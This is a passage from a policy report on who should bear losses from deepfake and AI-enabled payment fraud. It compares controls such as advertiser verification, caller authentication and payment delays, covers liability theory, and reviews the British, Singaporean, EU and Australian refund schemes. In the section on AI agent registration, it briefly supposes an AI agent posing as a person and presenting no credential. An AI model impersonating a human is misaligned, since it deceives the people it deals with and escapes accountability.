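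Labels can also be hard to find. On Instagram, 40% of the AI labels the auditors recorded appeared only in a post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. YouTube's labels don't affect how widely the site recommends a video, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*.

### Controls that do not depend on spotting a fake

Companies can run some checks that work no matter how convincing a fake is, just as calling back a saved number does. None of the experiments and audits above tested these checks, so the case for them rests on how they work and on what happened to individual victims.

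A platform can ask advertisers to prove who they are and, if they offer investments, that the financial regulator has authorised them. In Mrs K's case, it could have looked up the firm behind the advert once, before anyone saw it, without having to work out whether the entrepreneur was real. It can do this for every advert, suspicious or not, just as a lawyer can check every citation. Criminals may still get through by setting up a front company or taking over a verified advertiser's account, and the check doesn't cover ordinary posts or private messages.

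Telephone companies can authenticate the number a call comes from. The company where the call starts adds a digital signature to vouch that the caller may use that number, and the receiving company checks it. American carriers use one such system, STIR/SHAKEN. If it works along the whole route, it can expose a false number like the one Sharon Brightwell saw on her screen. But the signature covers only the number, not the person speaking. A fraudster who says "this is my temporary phone", as Dawn's did, can use his own number.

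Banks can delay payments that are unusual for a customer, such as a first large transfer to a new payee. This too produces false alarms. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a bank's rule holds back half of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the genuine ones. Out of a million payments, the bank would hold 50 fraudulent ones and about 10,000 genuine ones. Most customers making genuine payments would only have to wait, which is much less harmful than losing their savings, though a late payment for a house could be costly.

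The bank also has to act during the delay. Mrs K resent a returned payment even after four days, and Mr D gave misleading answers, so questions may not help either. The bank can show the customer specific evidence, such as a regulator's warning about the firm, or ask the receiving bank about the payee's account. If the money has already left, the receiving bank can freeze what remains, which is why a quick alert like Fideuram's matters.

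Registration could do something similar for AI agents. *AI Identity* distinguishes between credentials, which set out what an agent may do, and provenance, which shows what model it uses and who deployed it. An agent could present a signed credential when it opens an account or contacts a customer, and the platform could then tell the people it deals with that it is an AI and who is responsible for it. This would help when deployers are honest. But an agent posing as a person won't present a credential, and a platform can't treat a missing one as suspicious unless real people have to prove they are human.

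### The privacy cost of identity checks

Requiring everyone to prove who they are would take anonymity away from people who need it, such as someone hiding from a violent partner or an employee exposing a crime. Stores of identity documents attract thieves, and people without the right documents could lose access to services they depend on. The requirement would expose every user to these risks in order to catch a small number of impostors.

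The objection is much weaker against the other controls. An advertiser pays to reach the public and has little claim to do so anonymously. A telephone company already knows which numbers it has assigned to its customers, and a bank already sees their payments. Platforms could also limit identity checks to accounts that advertise, collect money or contact large numbers of strangers. For everyone else, a trusted organisation could issue a credential that confirms the holder is a person without revealing their name, although it would still have to check people before issuing one.

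*Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI-generated content carry a hidden identifier for the user who made it, so that investigators could trace harmful material to its source. This might lead the police to a careless fraudster, but it could also be used to identify the author of a political satire, and it would miss people who run open models on their own computers.

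Sharing data between companies involves a similar trade-off. If Halifax and the platform that showed Mrs K the advert had combined what they knew, they might have recognised the fraud, but permanently linking records of what people watch and what they spend would expose private information about every customer. Sharing only the names and account numbers of suspected fraudsters would intrude less, but anyone listed by mistake would need a way to get off the list.

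### What each party can see

| Party | Tool | What it sees that the user cannot | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Detector | Traces in the pixels that people miss | Five ordinary detectors flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of real political clips (Cakiroglu and colleagues) |
| Platform | Provenance and watermark reader | The file's signed history and hidden marks | Four platforms left 23 of 59 AI uploads unlabelled (*Drowning in AI Slop*) |
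| Platform | Combined user reports and bot detectors | Behaviour and complaints across many accounts | Nobody reported 38 of 80 bots (La Gatta and colleagues) |
| Platform | Advertiser verification | Who is paying for the advert | Front companies and stolen accounts can pass |
| Telephone company | Caller authentication | Whether the caller may use the number | A fraudster with a number of his own passes |
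| Sending bank | Payment delay | How the payment compares with the customer's usual ones | A determined customer may mislead the bank or pay again |
| Receiving bank | Account freeze | Money arriving from several victims and moving on | The money may already have gone |
| Developer | Watermark, or refusal of a request | What the user asked for and which content its model made | Open models may leave no mark |
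| Deployer of an AI agent | Registration and signed credentials | Which model the agent uses and what it may do | An agent posing as a person presents no credential |

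## Choosing a liability rule

A liability rule determines who bears the loss from fraud, and so affects how much care each party takes to prevent it. Platforms, banks and telephone companies can run checks that users cannot, but checks cost money, and a firm that never bears the loss has little reason to pay for them.

### Five rules and what a victim must prove

| Rule | Who bears the loss | What the victim must prove |
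|---|---|---|
| Loss stays with the user | The user | Nothing helps, because nobody else owes anything |
| Negligence | The firm, if it was careless | The firm took less care than was reasonable, and this caused the loss |
| Strict liability | The firm, careless or not | The firm's activity caused the loss |
| Fixed sharing | Each party, in shares set in advance | The rule covers this kind of fraud |
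| Mandatory reimbursement with exceptions | The firm, unless it proves an exception | The rule covers this kind of fraud |

Negligence is hard for victims to prove, because they have to find out what happened inside the firm and then show that more care would have made a difference. Mr D's complaint failed on that last point, because more questions would not have stopped him. Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to show carelessness, but the rule often comes with a defence of contributory negligence, which clears the firm of liability if the victim was careless.

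The 50/50 split in Mrs K's case depended on fault on both sides, an approach lawyers call comparative negligence. A fixed-sharing rule would also have given her half, but without anyone examining why she took out loans.

In 1977, a US commission on electronic payments proposed an early form of reimbursement with exceptions. Marmarellis (1980) quoted it with approval in *Judd v. Citibank*, a New York judgment about cash machines. A customer would bear an unauthorised withdrawal only if the bank could prove that the customer's negligence had substantially contributed to it and that the bank itself had taken reasonable care. Negligence would cover only writing the PIN on the card, keeping the two together, or voluntarily letting someone else have them. Such a short list leaves little to argue about, whereas a broad exception, such as the "no reasonable basis for believing" test that Halifax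 relied on, brings back much of the dispute that a reimbursement rule could avoid.

Shavell's (2005) survey, *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that the American liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. Strict liability tends to produce more claims, but each claim costs more to decide under negligence, so neither rule is clearly cheaper overall.

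### When a precaution is worth its cost

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had left the day before, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that a precaution is due when its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the loss, L:

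B < PL

Lawyers usually apply the formula to the party accused of causing harm, but Hand applied it to the barge's owner, who was a victim. He held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, so the owner could recover only a third of the damages for the sinking from each of the two other companies and had to bear the last third.

The formula can give the wrong answer when a precaution only partly works. Suppose a customer has a 1% chance of losing £1,000, and a check costs £5 of the customer's time. PL is £10, so the formula seems to require the check. But if the check only lowers the risk from 1% to 0.9%, it saves £1 on average, which is less than it costs. Shavell's version avoids this mistake by treating care as worthwhile only if it costs less than the *reduction* in probability times the loss.

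Often two parties could each do something to prevent an accident. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed looking for the "least-cost avoider", the party who can avoid the accident more cheaply. As Shavell points out, this idea assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone, in which case only the one who can do so more cheaply should act. Payment fraud rarely fits that assumption, since neither a customer nor a bank can stop every scam.

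Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, separates accidents that only the injurer can realistically influence from those that depend on both sides. His examples of the one-sided kind include a burst water main that floods a basement and a surgeon who performs the wrong operation on an unconscious patient. The patient could have hired a second surgeon to watch the first, but the cost would be far too high. A harm can therefore count as one-sided even if the victim could in theory have prevented it. Preventing road accidents between drivers and pedestrians takes care from both.

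For one-sided harms, negligence and strict liability lead to the same level of care if the court sets the standard correctly. Under negligence, a firm that meets the standard owes nothing, so meeting it is cheaper than paying for the harm. Under strict liability, the firm pays for all the harm, so it chooses the level of care that minimizes the combined cost of care and harm.

The rules differ when a court can't observe the care in question. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the mirror. A court probably can't observe how well a bank tunes its fraud software either, but strict liability still gives the bank a reason to do it well. Strict liability also makes prices reflect the harm that remains after everyone has been careful. Taxi fares that leave out the cost of accidents are too low, so people take too many rides. Instant payments to strangers could also be priced too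 low and overused.

When both firms and victims can reduce the risk, strict liability with no defence gives victims no financial reason to be careful, because the firm covers their whole loss. A defence of contributory negligence restores that reason. An ordinary negligence rule also gives victims a reason to be careful, because they bear the loss whenever the firm has taken enough care.

### When the user's care stops working

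Let x be what the firm spends on care, y what the user spends in time and effort, p(x, y) the probability of a loss, and h its size. The aim is to make the total cost as small as possible:

x + y + p(x, y)h

Another pound of user care is worth spending only if it lowers expected losses, p(x, y)h, by more than a pound. If fakes become so convincing that the user's effort no longer changes p, every pound of y adds a pound to total costs without reducing expected losses, so the best value of y is zero. Only the firm can then reduce a harm that once needed care from both sides.

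Even if people cannot tell AI-generated content from real content, a law could still require them to check and deny refunds to scam victims who didn't. Checking would take effort without reducing their risk, and just as many scams would succeed. The requirement would only change who bears the losses.

Letting a bank refuse claims on the ground that the customer should have noticed could make people less safe. If the bank can refuse a quarter of all claims this way, it will choose its precautions as if each loss were a quarter smaller.

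This argument applies separately to each kind of care. A duty to judge whether a voice is real may become useless while a duty to call back on a saved number still works. Similarly, if a person's approval never stops an AI agent from taking a dangerous action, requiring that approval only helps to decide whom to blame.

A New York court reached a similar result in *Ognibene v. Citibank* (1981). A man standing between two cash machines pretended to be on the phone to customer service. He watched a customer enter his PIN, then asked to borrow the card to test the other machine, and withdrew $400. Citibank knew about this trick and had put up signs telling customers not to let anyone else use their card. Judge Thorpe found the signs inadequate because they did not explain the danger, and a customer who believed his PIN was still secret would not see it. She put the loss on the bank, which had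 set up the service and could tighten its security.

### A worked example with 1,000 scams

The numbers here are invented. Fraudsters attempt 1,000 scams, and without any precautions 400 succeed, each taking £1,000. The total loss is £400,000.

Users could try to check whether each request for money is genuine. This takes £50,000 worth of their time, mostly spent on genuine requests. Alternatively, the bank could delay unusual payments, which costs £100,000, including the trouble it causes customers whose payments are genuine. The delay stops half of the scams that would otherwise succeed. The table shows the total cost of precautions and fraud when users stop different shares of scams, assuming that their check stops the same share with or without the delay.

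| Who acts | User check stops 5% | User check stops 20% | User check stops 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £400,000 | £400,000 | £400,000 |
| Users only | £430,000 | £370,000 | £290,000 |
| Bank only | £300,000 | £300,000 | £300,000 |
| Both | £340,000 | £310,000 | £270,000 |

At 5%, the user check is worse than doing nothing. The bank should act alone, and a duty on users would waste £40,000 even with the delay in place.

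At 20%, the user check would be worthwhile if the bank did nothing, because it would cost £50,000 and save £80,000. A court that looked only at the user might call someone who skipped the check careless. But once the bank delays payments, only 200 scams are left for users to catch, and the check still costs £50,000 but saves only £40,000. Whether the user check is reasonable therefore depends on what the bank does.

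Adding the check to the delay saves more than it costs if the check stops more than 25% of scams. If it stops 40%, shared care is the cheapest arrangement.

A delay may make the user's check work. A frightened parent might catch 5% of fakes during a call but 40% with an hour to phone the child on a saved number. Shared care would then be cheapest, at £270,000, even though the user check alone costs more than it saves. But if the bank and its customers both catch only the clumsiest scams, adding the user check to the delay would save less than the table shows.

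The liability rule determines whether the bank acts. If customers bear every loss, the bank saves nothing by spending £100,000 on a delay. It could advertise its greater safety and charge more for it, but this would work only if customers could tell which banks are safer. Shavell compares this to food poisoning. If diners can't tell which restaurants are clean, a clean restaurant can't charge more, and all of them will take too little care.

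Fixed sharing also weakens the incentive. If the bank refunds half of each loss and pays the whole cost of the delay, it spends £100,000 to save £100,000 in refunds, so it gains nothing by introducing the delay. If the delay cost £120,000, it would still produce a net saving of £80,000 for everyone combined, but the bank would lose £20,000. Shavell finds the same problem when several firms share strict liability but act independently, as a platform and two banks might. Each firm takes too little care because it saves only its own share of the loss. A negligence rule between the firms avoids this, because if only one firm took too little care, it would owe the whole amount.

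### Cash machines in Britain and the United States

Banks had this argument decades ago over "phantom withdrawals", which customers saw on their statements but said they had not made. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, compared outcomes in two countries that assigned the loss to different parties. He was then advising customers who were suing British banks.

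American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud. Dorothy Judd's case against Citibank shows why the burden of proof matters. She disputed $800 of withdrawals and had a letter from her employer saying that she was at work at the time. Citibank produced computer printouts, and a branch manager testified that only the customer could know the code. The judge, Marmarellis, would not accept that a credible witness contradicted by a machine's records faces "an unmeetable burden of proof".

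British banks denied that their systems were ever at fault. When customers complained, the banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. The banks also argued that most disputed withdrawals took place near the customer's home or work, which suggested that customers had been careless. Anderson noted that thefts by staff at the local branch would produce the same pattern.

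British bankers predicted that an American rule would bring an avalanche of false claims, but in the United States such claims cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year. In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two out of three million daily transactions. Under pressure from the lawsuit, the estimate rose to one in 250,000, then one in 100,000, then one in 34,000. Anderson guessed that the true figure was about one in 10,000.

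The British arrangement gave banks little reason to investigate. Branch staff turned complaints away, so there was no central record that might have revealed a pattern, and dishonest employees knew they were unlikely to get caught. In *Liability and Computer Security*, Anderson describes a policeman who found six withdrawals he did not recall making, totalling £460. His bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception. The trial revealed that the bank had never properly investigated his withdrawals, or another 150 to 200 that other customers disputed.

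Anderson was surprised to find that British banks, which bore less of the loss, had bought special hardware to protect PINs, while most American banks used only software. He concluded that the British banks wanted the hardware as evidence of their diligence when they fought customers' claims. American banks could gain only from actual security, and most saw no point in buying the hardware. In riskier cities they installed cameras, which could help show who had made a withdrawal. Liability seems to have affected what banks bought as well as how much they spent.

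Anderson and Moore later summarised the comparison in *The Economics of Information Security*, writing that British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. They blamed moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) credits the economist Hal Varian with that explanation.

The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. The two countries differed in more than their liability rules, none of these papers gives fraud totals for both over the same period, and the hardware is only one part of a security budget. The accounts of how British banks treated complaints are more informative, because they show how shielding a bank from losses can lead it to miss fraud. The $15,000 figure is less useful for judging today's scams, because it concerns cash withdrawals, which are usually small, and someone making a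 false claim about a bank transfer could ask for far more.

### Problems with making firms pay

Moral hazard is the usual objection to refunds, since customers who expect their money back may stop being careful. The theory supports this objection only where their care would have lowered the risk. In those cases, the rule can keep an incentive to be careful by refusing refunds to people who skip a specific, workable check, or by making every victim bear a small part of the loss. Insurers use the second method when they can't observe their customers' care. Customers also have other reasons to avoid fraud, because a refund doesn't make up for the fear and humiliation. Britain's reimbursement rules since 2024 offer some evidence of how much less careful people become.

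Some of the parties who cause the harm can't be found or can't pay. The fraudster has usually disappeared, and a small developer that released a voice-cloning tool may have almost no money. A firm with £10,000 that could cause £100,000 of harm has only £10,000 to lose, so it will take only as much care as a £10,000 loss would justify. Raising damages can help when a firm is rich but hard to catch. If victims identify it in one case out of four, damages of four times the loss restore the right incentive. But higher damages don't deter a firm that already can't pay.

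For those cases, Shavell suggests holding a second party liable if it has some control over the first, as when a large contractor is liable for a small subcontractor. A platform that sells advertising space to a fraudster has that kind of control, and so does a bank that gives the fraudster an account. Compulsory insurance is another option. It works best when the insurer can see how careful the firm is and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise, it can make the firm less careful.

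Banks that have to pay refunds will probably recover the cost from all their customers. In the worked example, the delay and the remaining fraud cost £300,000, or at most £3 for each of the 100,000 customers. Without refunds, 200 people would lose £1,000 each. Most people would probably accept that trade, much as they buy insurance. The price would also reflect more of the service's true cost, even for customers who underestimate the risk of fraud. Spreading the cost is less fair to customers who never make risky payments or can hardly afford the extra charge. Shavell deliberately leaves the distribution of costs out of his model, so the theory does not address this problem. A bank could partly address it by charging more for the riskiest types of payment.

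Newly liable firms may also become too cautious. Shavell shows that if courts sometimes misjudge how careful a firm was, firms will tend to do more than the law requires to be safe. A clear standard reduces that problem. Strict liability avoids it in theory, because the firm weighs the cost of each precaution against the harm it prevents.

But a bank doesn't bear all the losses from blocking a genuine payment, nor does a platform bear all the harm from deleting a genuine video. Suppose the bank in the example considers a longer delay that would stop another 50 scams and save it £50,000 in refunds. The delay would cost the bank £30,000 and its customers £70,000 in missed deadlines and wasted time. The bank would gain £20,000, but the bank and its customers together would lose £50,000. The remedy is to make the firm pay for these mistakes too, for example by compensating customers for needless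 delays, or to limit how long it may hold a payment. Deleting genuine content harms the speaker and an audience who may never learn what they missed, so a quick right of appeal is probably more useful there than compensation.

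## Sharing the losses from payment fraud

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a fraudster tricks someone into instructing their bank to send money. Britain now requires payment providers (banks and similar firms) to refund most victims. Singapore, the EU and Australia have narrower schemes or make refunds depend on what a company did wrong. American federal law still leaves most of these losses with the customer.

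### How a British claim works

The British rule took effect on 7 October 2024, about a month after Mrs K's last payment. It applies to Faster Payments, which handles most everyday bank transfers, and to CHAPS, which handles large same-day ones. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), written for the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), sets out the main terms. A claim goes roughly as follows.

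1. The victim reports the scam to the sending provider within 13 months. Individuals, very small businesses and charities can claim.

2. The sending provider checks that the rule covers the payment. It doesn't cover international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, disputes with genuine sellers, or transfers between two accounts that the victim controls.

3. The provider considers whether the customer met the "consumer standard of caution". Customers must take account of relevant warnings, report the scam promptly, answer the provider's questions and agree to a police report where necessary. To refuse a refund on this ground, the provider must prove that the customer fell short through gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary lapse.

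4. The provider refunds the customer within five business days, though it can take longer if it needs more information.

5. It may deduct an excess of up to £100, and it doesn't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim. More than 99% of reimbursable claims are below that cap.

6. The receiving provider, which held the account the money went to, pays half of the refund.

Providers cannot apply the standard of caution or the excess to a vulnerable customer whose circumstances made it materially harder to resist the scam.

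Only one of the standard's four parts, the duty to heed warnings, concerns what the customer did before paying. None of them requires the customer to have recognised a fake. Under the older voluntary code, Halifax could dispute whether Mrs K had a reasonable basis for believing in the investment. The new exception is closer to the short list of careless acts that the US commission proposed for cash machines in 1977.

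Mr D would probably still get nothing, because he sent his £400,000 to an account in his own name. The rule covers such transfers only if the evidence shows that the customer did not control the receiving account.

Making the receiving provider pay half was a big change because receiving banks had generally refunded nothing. Before that, a bank that gave a fraudster an account had little financial reason to look closely at the money coming in.

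### Refunds and fraud since the rule began

The latest official figures, from PSR (2026), cover the 18 months to 31 March 2026. Customers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 were in scope. Providers refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in in-scope claims, and closed 82% of claims within five business days. The average in-scope loss was about £1,200, so a £100 excess is a noticeable share of it.

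The 88% leaves out claims that providers judged ineligible. Frontier Economics counted nearly all confirmed APP fraud over Faster Payments and found that the share refunded had risen from 54% to 65%. That share ranged from 21% to 94% across providers. Differences in record-keeping explain some of the variation, but providers also apply the rule differently. One refused more than a quarter of its cases because of the standard of caution, while others never used it.

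The 13-month limit may exclude many victims of investment scams. Frontier Economics cites 594 cases from Refundee, a firm that represents fraud victims, which suggest that people take up to 18 months on average to report these scams. Refundee's clients may be slower to report than most, but investment scams often last as long as the victim believes in the returns.

In the first year after the rule began, the value of APP scams sent by Faster Payments was about 21% lower than in 2023, a drop of £73 million. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported a rise in claims for 2025, but it counts claims when providers close them, and many of the claims closed that year concerned older scams.

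It is harder to say how much of the fall the rule caused, because it applied to every provider at once and left no group for comparison. Frontier Economics relies partly on differences between providers. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. This is consistent with liability changing behaviour, since the worst performers had the most to lose. However, unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway, which weakens this evidence.

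Providers also told Frontier Economics that the rule had led them to introduce or speed up controls such as payment holds and closer monitoring of incoming money. Taken together, the evidence suggests that the rule probably caused part of the fall, but it does not support PSR's claim that the number of scams fell by nearly 35,000 "due to the policy".

Some fraudsters may have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses from international APP scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, although they were already growing before the rule was final.

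The banks' total refund bill did not change, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss. But preventing fraud and handling claims cost them an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, which is less than the £73 million fall in fraud. If one adds an estimated £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported, and attributes the whole £39 million rise in international fraud to the rule, the result is between a net cost of £4 million and a net benefit of £8 million.

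The rule roughly breaks even on those assumptions. Frontier Economics thinks the true result is probably better, because fraud would have grown without the rule. The calculation also leaves out the distress people avoid when a scam fails.

### Whether customers became less careful

The PSR reports no sign that people have become significantly less cautious, although banks worried that refunds would create moral hazard. It cites the low share of claims that providers rejected for lack of care, which was 3% over the 18 months and 2% in the first quarter of 2026.

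That is a poor measure of caution. Providers told Frontier Economics that the exception is hard to use even when they think a customer was careless, so careless customers who get refunds don't show up in the figures.

The fall in losses is better evidence. If customers became more careless, the effect was too small to offset the banks' new controls and whatever else reduced fraud. The number of scam payments did rise again in spring and summer 2025, mainly in low-value scams such as fake sales of goods. Carelessness might appear first in such scams, but Frontier Economics found some evidence that fraudsters were also splitting the same scam into several smaller payments.

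Most people may not have known that they had less reason to be careful. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers were aware of the rule, and only half of APP scam victims sought a refund. The first year therefore provides little evidence of how customers will behave once refunds are widely known.

Customers can also abuse a refund rule by inventing a scam. Providers rejected 0.5% of claims by value for this reason, though a few suspect that more claims are false than they can prove. False claims about cash machines also cost American banks little.

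### Singapore's order of payment

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework has applied since 16 December 2024. It gives banks and telecoms companies specific duties, and a company pays only if it breaches one of them. IMDA, the country's telecoms regulator, calls this a "waterfall" in its guide *Understanding the Proposed Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)*.

The bank is first in line to cover the loss, and is expected to pay if it failed in a duty, such as notifying the customer of outgoing payments. If the bank met its duties, the telecoms company checks its own conduct and pays if it was at fault. If neither breached a duty, the victim gets nothing under the framework.

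Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024) lists the duties of telecoms companies, which must block texts that carry a sender's name unless the texts come from an authorised distributor, and must scan all texts for known malicious links. Banks must block or hold payments for at least 24 hours when someone is rapidly draining an account. Because these duties are specific, a company can tell in advance what it has to do.

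But the framework covers only phishing, in which a scammer lures the victim to a fake website, collects their account details and then makes the payment. *Singapore Shared Responsibility Framework Starts* (Fintech News Singapore, 2024) notes that the framework excludes malware, hacking and identity theft. It also excludes payments that victims make themselves. *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (Gan, 2026) reports that 79% of scam cases involved such transfers as of the first half of 2025.

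Gan Kim Yong, who chairs Singapore's central bank, argues that even sophisticated software struggles to tell scam payments from ordinary ones. Many of the payments that banks flag are legitimate, and the 24-hour holds have already inconvenienced customers. This is a good reason not to blame a bank for every scam it misses, but a weaker reason to refuse refunds, since victims get refunds under the British rule whether or not the bank should have caught the fraud.

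Victims outside the framework can still ask their bank for a goodwill payment or take the case to a dispute resolution centre. Singapore has also tried to stop more fraud without changing who bears the loss. CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026) reports on a September 2026 law that also lets police have scam accounts disabled. Members of parliament worried that innocent people's accounts could be suspended.

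### The EU's new rules

The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation is not yet law. Negotiators reached a deal in November 2025. The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to Berryman (2026) in *Two EU sites, two clocks*. As of early November 2026, Parliament still had to vote on the text at second reading. Ecovis (2026), in *RegRally Insights*, expects the rules to apply about 21 months after publication. Even if they were published in January 2027, they would not apply until around October 2028.

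RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users* describes a full refund for customers who are deceived by someone posing as their bank, provided they report the fraud to the police and the bank. According to Ecovis, the provider pays for other authorised push payment (APP) scams if it failed to take adequate measures to prevent fraud. Providers must also check that the payee's name matches the account.

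The refund therefore depends on whom the fraudster imitates. Customers get a refund if the cloned voice claims to be from the bank's fraud team, but if it imitates a customer's daughter, the customer and the bank have to argue over whether the bank took enough precautions. This distinction makes more sense as a way to influence banks than as a way to protect people who cannot recognise a fake, because the daughter's voice may be just as convincing. A bank decides how it contacts its customers and could, for example, let them confirm in its app that a call is genuine, but it can do nothing similar for calls from their relatives.

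Platforms would share some of the cost. A platform that leaves fraudulent content online after someone has reported it may have to reimburse a bank that has refunded the victim. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* says this applies "in certain cases". The platform would owe nothing for victims defrauded before the advert was reported. The rule would also give platforms little reason to look for unreported scam adverts.

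### Australia's duties for three industries

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework covers banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms. The government designated these industries in May 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026). Gilbert + Tobin (2026) reports that their main duties start on 31 March 2027, with penalties of up to A$50 million per breach. Victims will also be able to sue for damages.

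The framework sets out six principles, including preventing, detecting and disrupting scams. According to Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*, three of them require companies to take "reasonable steps", and separate codes give the details for each industry. This is close to a negligence rule, except that regulators can act before a victim has to prove anything.

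The Australian Treasury's *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* (2026) describes draft codes published in May. Large platforms would have to verify advertisers, check their financial licences and examine adverts before publishing them. Such checks might have stopped the advert that deceived Mrs K. The platform duties would apply to services with an average of 200,000 monthly Australian users, if the company's group has global revenue above A$1 billion. Banks would have to act on high-risk payments before the money leaves.

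The Treasury has also proposed automatic compensation for losses below A$3,000. Investigating a bank, a platform and a telecoms company over a small loss could easily cost more than the loss. The average British claim would fall below this limit, so Australia could end up handling a large share of cases much as Britain does.

Larger claims could be difficult to divide. Galvin and Kiley (2026) warn in *Scams Prevention Framework codes and rules* that victims will probably just ask their bank to pay, without helping it identify the platform or telecoms company involved. The bank would then struggle to recover anything from those companies.

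### Theft and deception in American law

Under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, a bank must refund most of a transfer that someone else made without the customer's authority. A customer who reports a lost card within two business days of learning of the loss is liable for at most $50. The protection also covers transfers by a thief who tricked the customer into handing over a card, login or other means of access.

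If the customer makes the transfer, however, it usually counts as authorised, even if everything the fraudster said was false. If a caller with a cloned voice persuades a customer to read out a security code and then uses it to take the money, the bank normally bears the loss. But if the caller persuades the customer to press "send", the customer bears the loss, even if the deception is identical.

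The distinction made more sense when a payment by the customer was good evidence that the customer wanted to make it. It also gives fraudsters no reason to avoid the second method, which doesn't require access to the account. Congress could change the rule, but Anya Schiffrin of Columbia University says in *How to Regulate Deepfake Financial Fraud* (Hendrix, 2026) that federal legislation on technology is currently very hard to pass.

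### The case for charging platforms

Schiffrin and Alice Marwick wrote the 2026 brief on deepfake financial fraud for Data & Society, an American research institute. They survey approaches around the world and argue that rules relying on individual vigilance cannot cope with "industrialized deception". They want institutions to bear more of the responsibility, and Schiffrin says in the interview with Hendrix that platforms should come first.

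She applies Calabresi's idea of the cheapest cost avoider to Facebook, which distributes scam adverts to huge audiences and earns money from them. Marwick adds that it is often too late to intervene once someone is sending money, because emotion has taken over and money that goes into cryptocurrency is usually gone for good. She says platforms and telecoms companies could greatly reduce losses worldwide if they cut contact between scammers and victims by even 30% to 50%.

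The argument works well for adverts because a platform can check an advertiser once and protect everyone who would have seen the advert, while banks have to examine each victim's payment separately. It works less well for a cloned voice on the telephone, because a fraudster who has a number and a short recording may not need an advert. Schiffrin also gives no figures in the interview for what prevention would cost each party, so the claim that platforms can do it most cheaply is plausible but not established. The British results suggest that banks can also help, even late in the scam.

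Banks make a similar complaint about platforms. Some people Frontier Economics consulted said the British rule puts the pressure on payment firms, although much of the fraud starts on online platforms and telephone networks. A refund rule for banks gives those platforms and networks no direct reason to change. The cost also varies between providers. For most, refunds rose by less than 0.5% of revenue or fell, but for one they rose by 2.6% of revenue. Some providers said that work on APP scams had taken resources away from fighting other fraud.

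Platforms object to paying as well. Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new payment services regulation* quotes CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, which says the EU deal "sides with Big Banks and Telcos" and makes life easier for fraudsters. The deal could help fraudsters if banks came to expect platforms to cover their refunds and cut back on their own checks. But the EU text limits that risk, since a platform pays only when it has ignored a report. The greater danger may be to honest advertisers, because a platform that could have to pay for leaving an advert up has a reason to remove anything that anyone reports.

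### One deepfake call under three schemes

Suppose a woman gets a call in a cloned version of her daughter's voice, asking for money after a car accident. The woman uses her banking app to send 10,000 pounds, Singapore dollars or euros to an account in the same country. By the time she reports it the next day, the account is empty. The table also shows what happens if the caller impersonates her bank, or if there is no call and a thief gets her login through a fake website. In each case she is not grossly negligent, and the EU results are based on rules that have been agreed but don't apply yet.

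| Scheme | Cloned voice of her daughter, she sends the money | Cloned voice of bank staff, she sends the money | Text leads to a fake bank website, thief sends the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Her bank refunds £9,900 to £10,000 and recovers half from the receiving bank | The same | Her bank normally refunds her under separate rules for unauthorised payments |
| Singapore | She bears the S$10,000, unless her bank makes a goodwill payment | The same | Her bank pays if it breached a duty, otherwise the telecoms company if it did, otherwise she bears the loss |
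| EU, as agreed | Her bank pays if its fraud prevention was inadequate, otherwise she bears the €10,000 | Her bank refunds €10,000 if she tells it and the police | Her bank refunds her |

Only the British scheme would dependably refund the money she sent after the call from her "daughter". Her bank could try to refuse if she had paid despite its warning about fake family emergencies, but it would have to prove gross negligence. That is difficult when a parent has just heard what sounds like her child in distress.

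In the EU, she would have to argue about fraud controls she cannot see. Her case would be stronger if the bank had let through an unusually large payment to a new payee without any check, and weaker if it had questioned her and she had insisted on paying.

None of the three schemes would have helped Sharon Brightwell, who withdrew the money and handed it over in cash. Singapore's telecoms duties cover only text messages, so a company that carried a call with a false number would owe nothing. Australia's draft telecoms code would cover calls, and treats the use of Australian numbers from overseas as high-risk.

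## Duties on platforms that carry AI content

American law usually protects a platform from lawsuits over what other people post on it, including fraudulent adverts. EU law protects it only until it learns that particular content is illegal. Newer laws variously require platforms to remove some content, assess risks, label AI-generated material or check advertisers. Only some of these laws require a platform to act before anyone has noticed a fake.

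### Hosting protection in America and Europe

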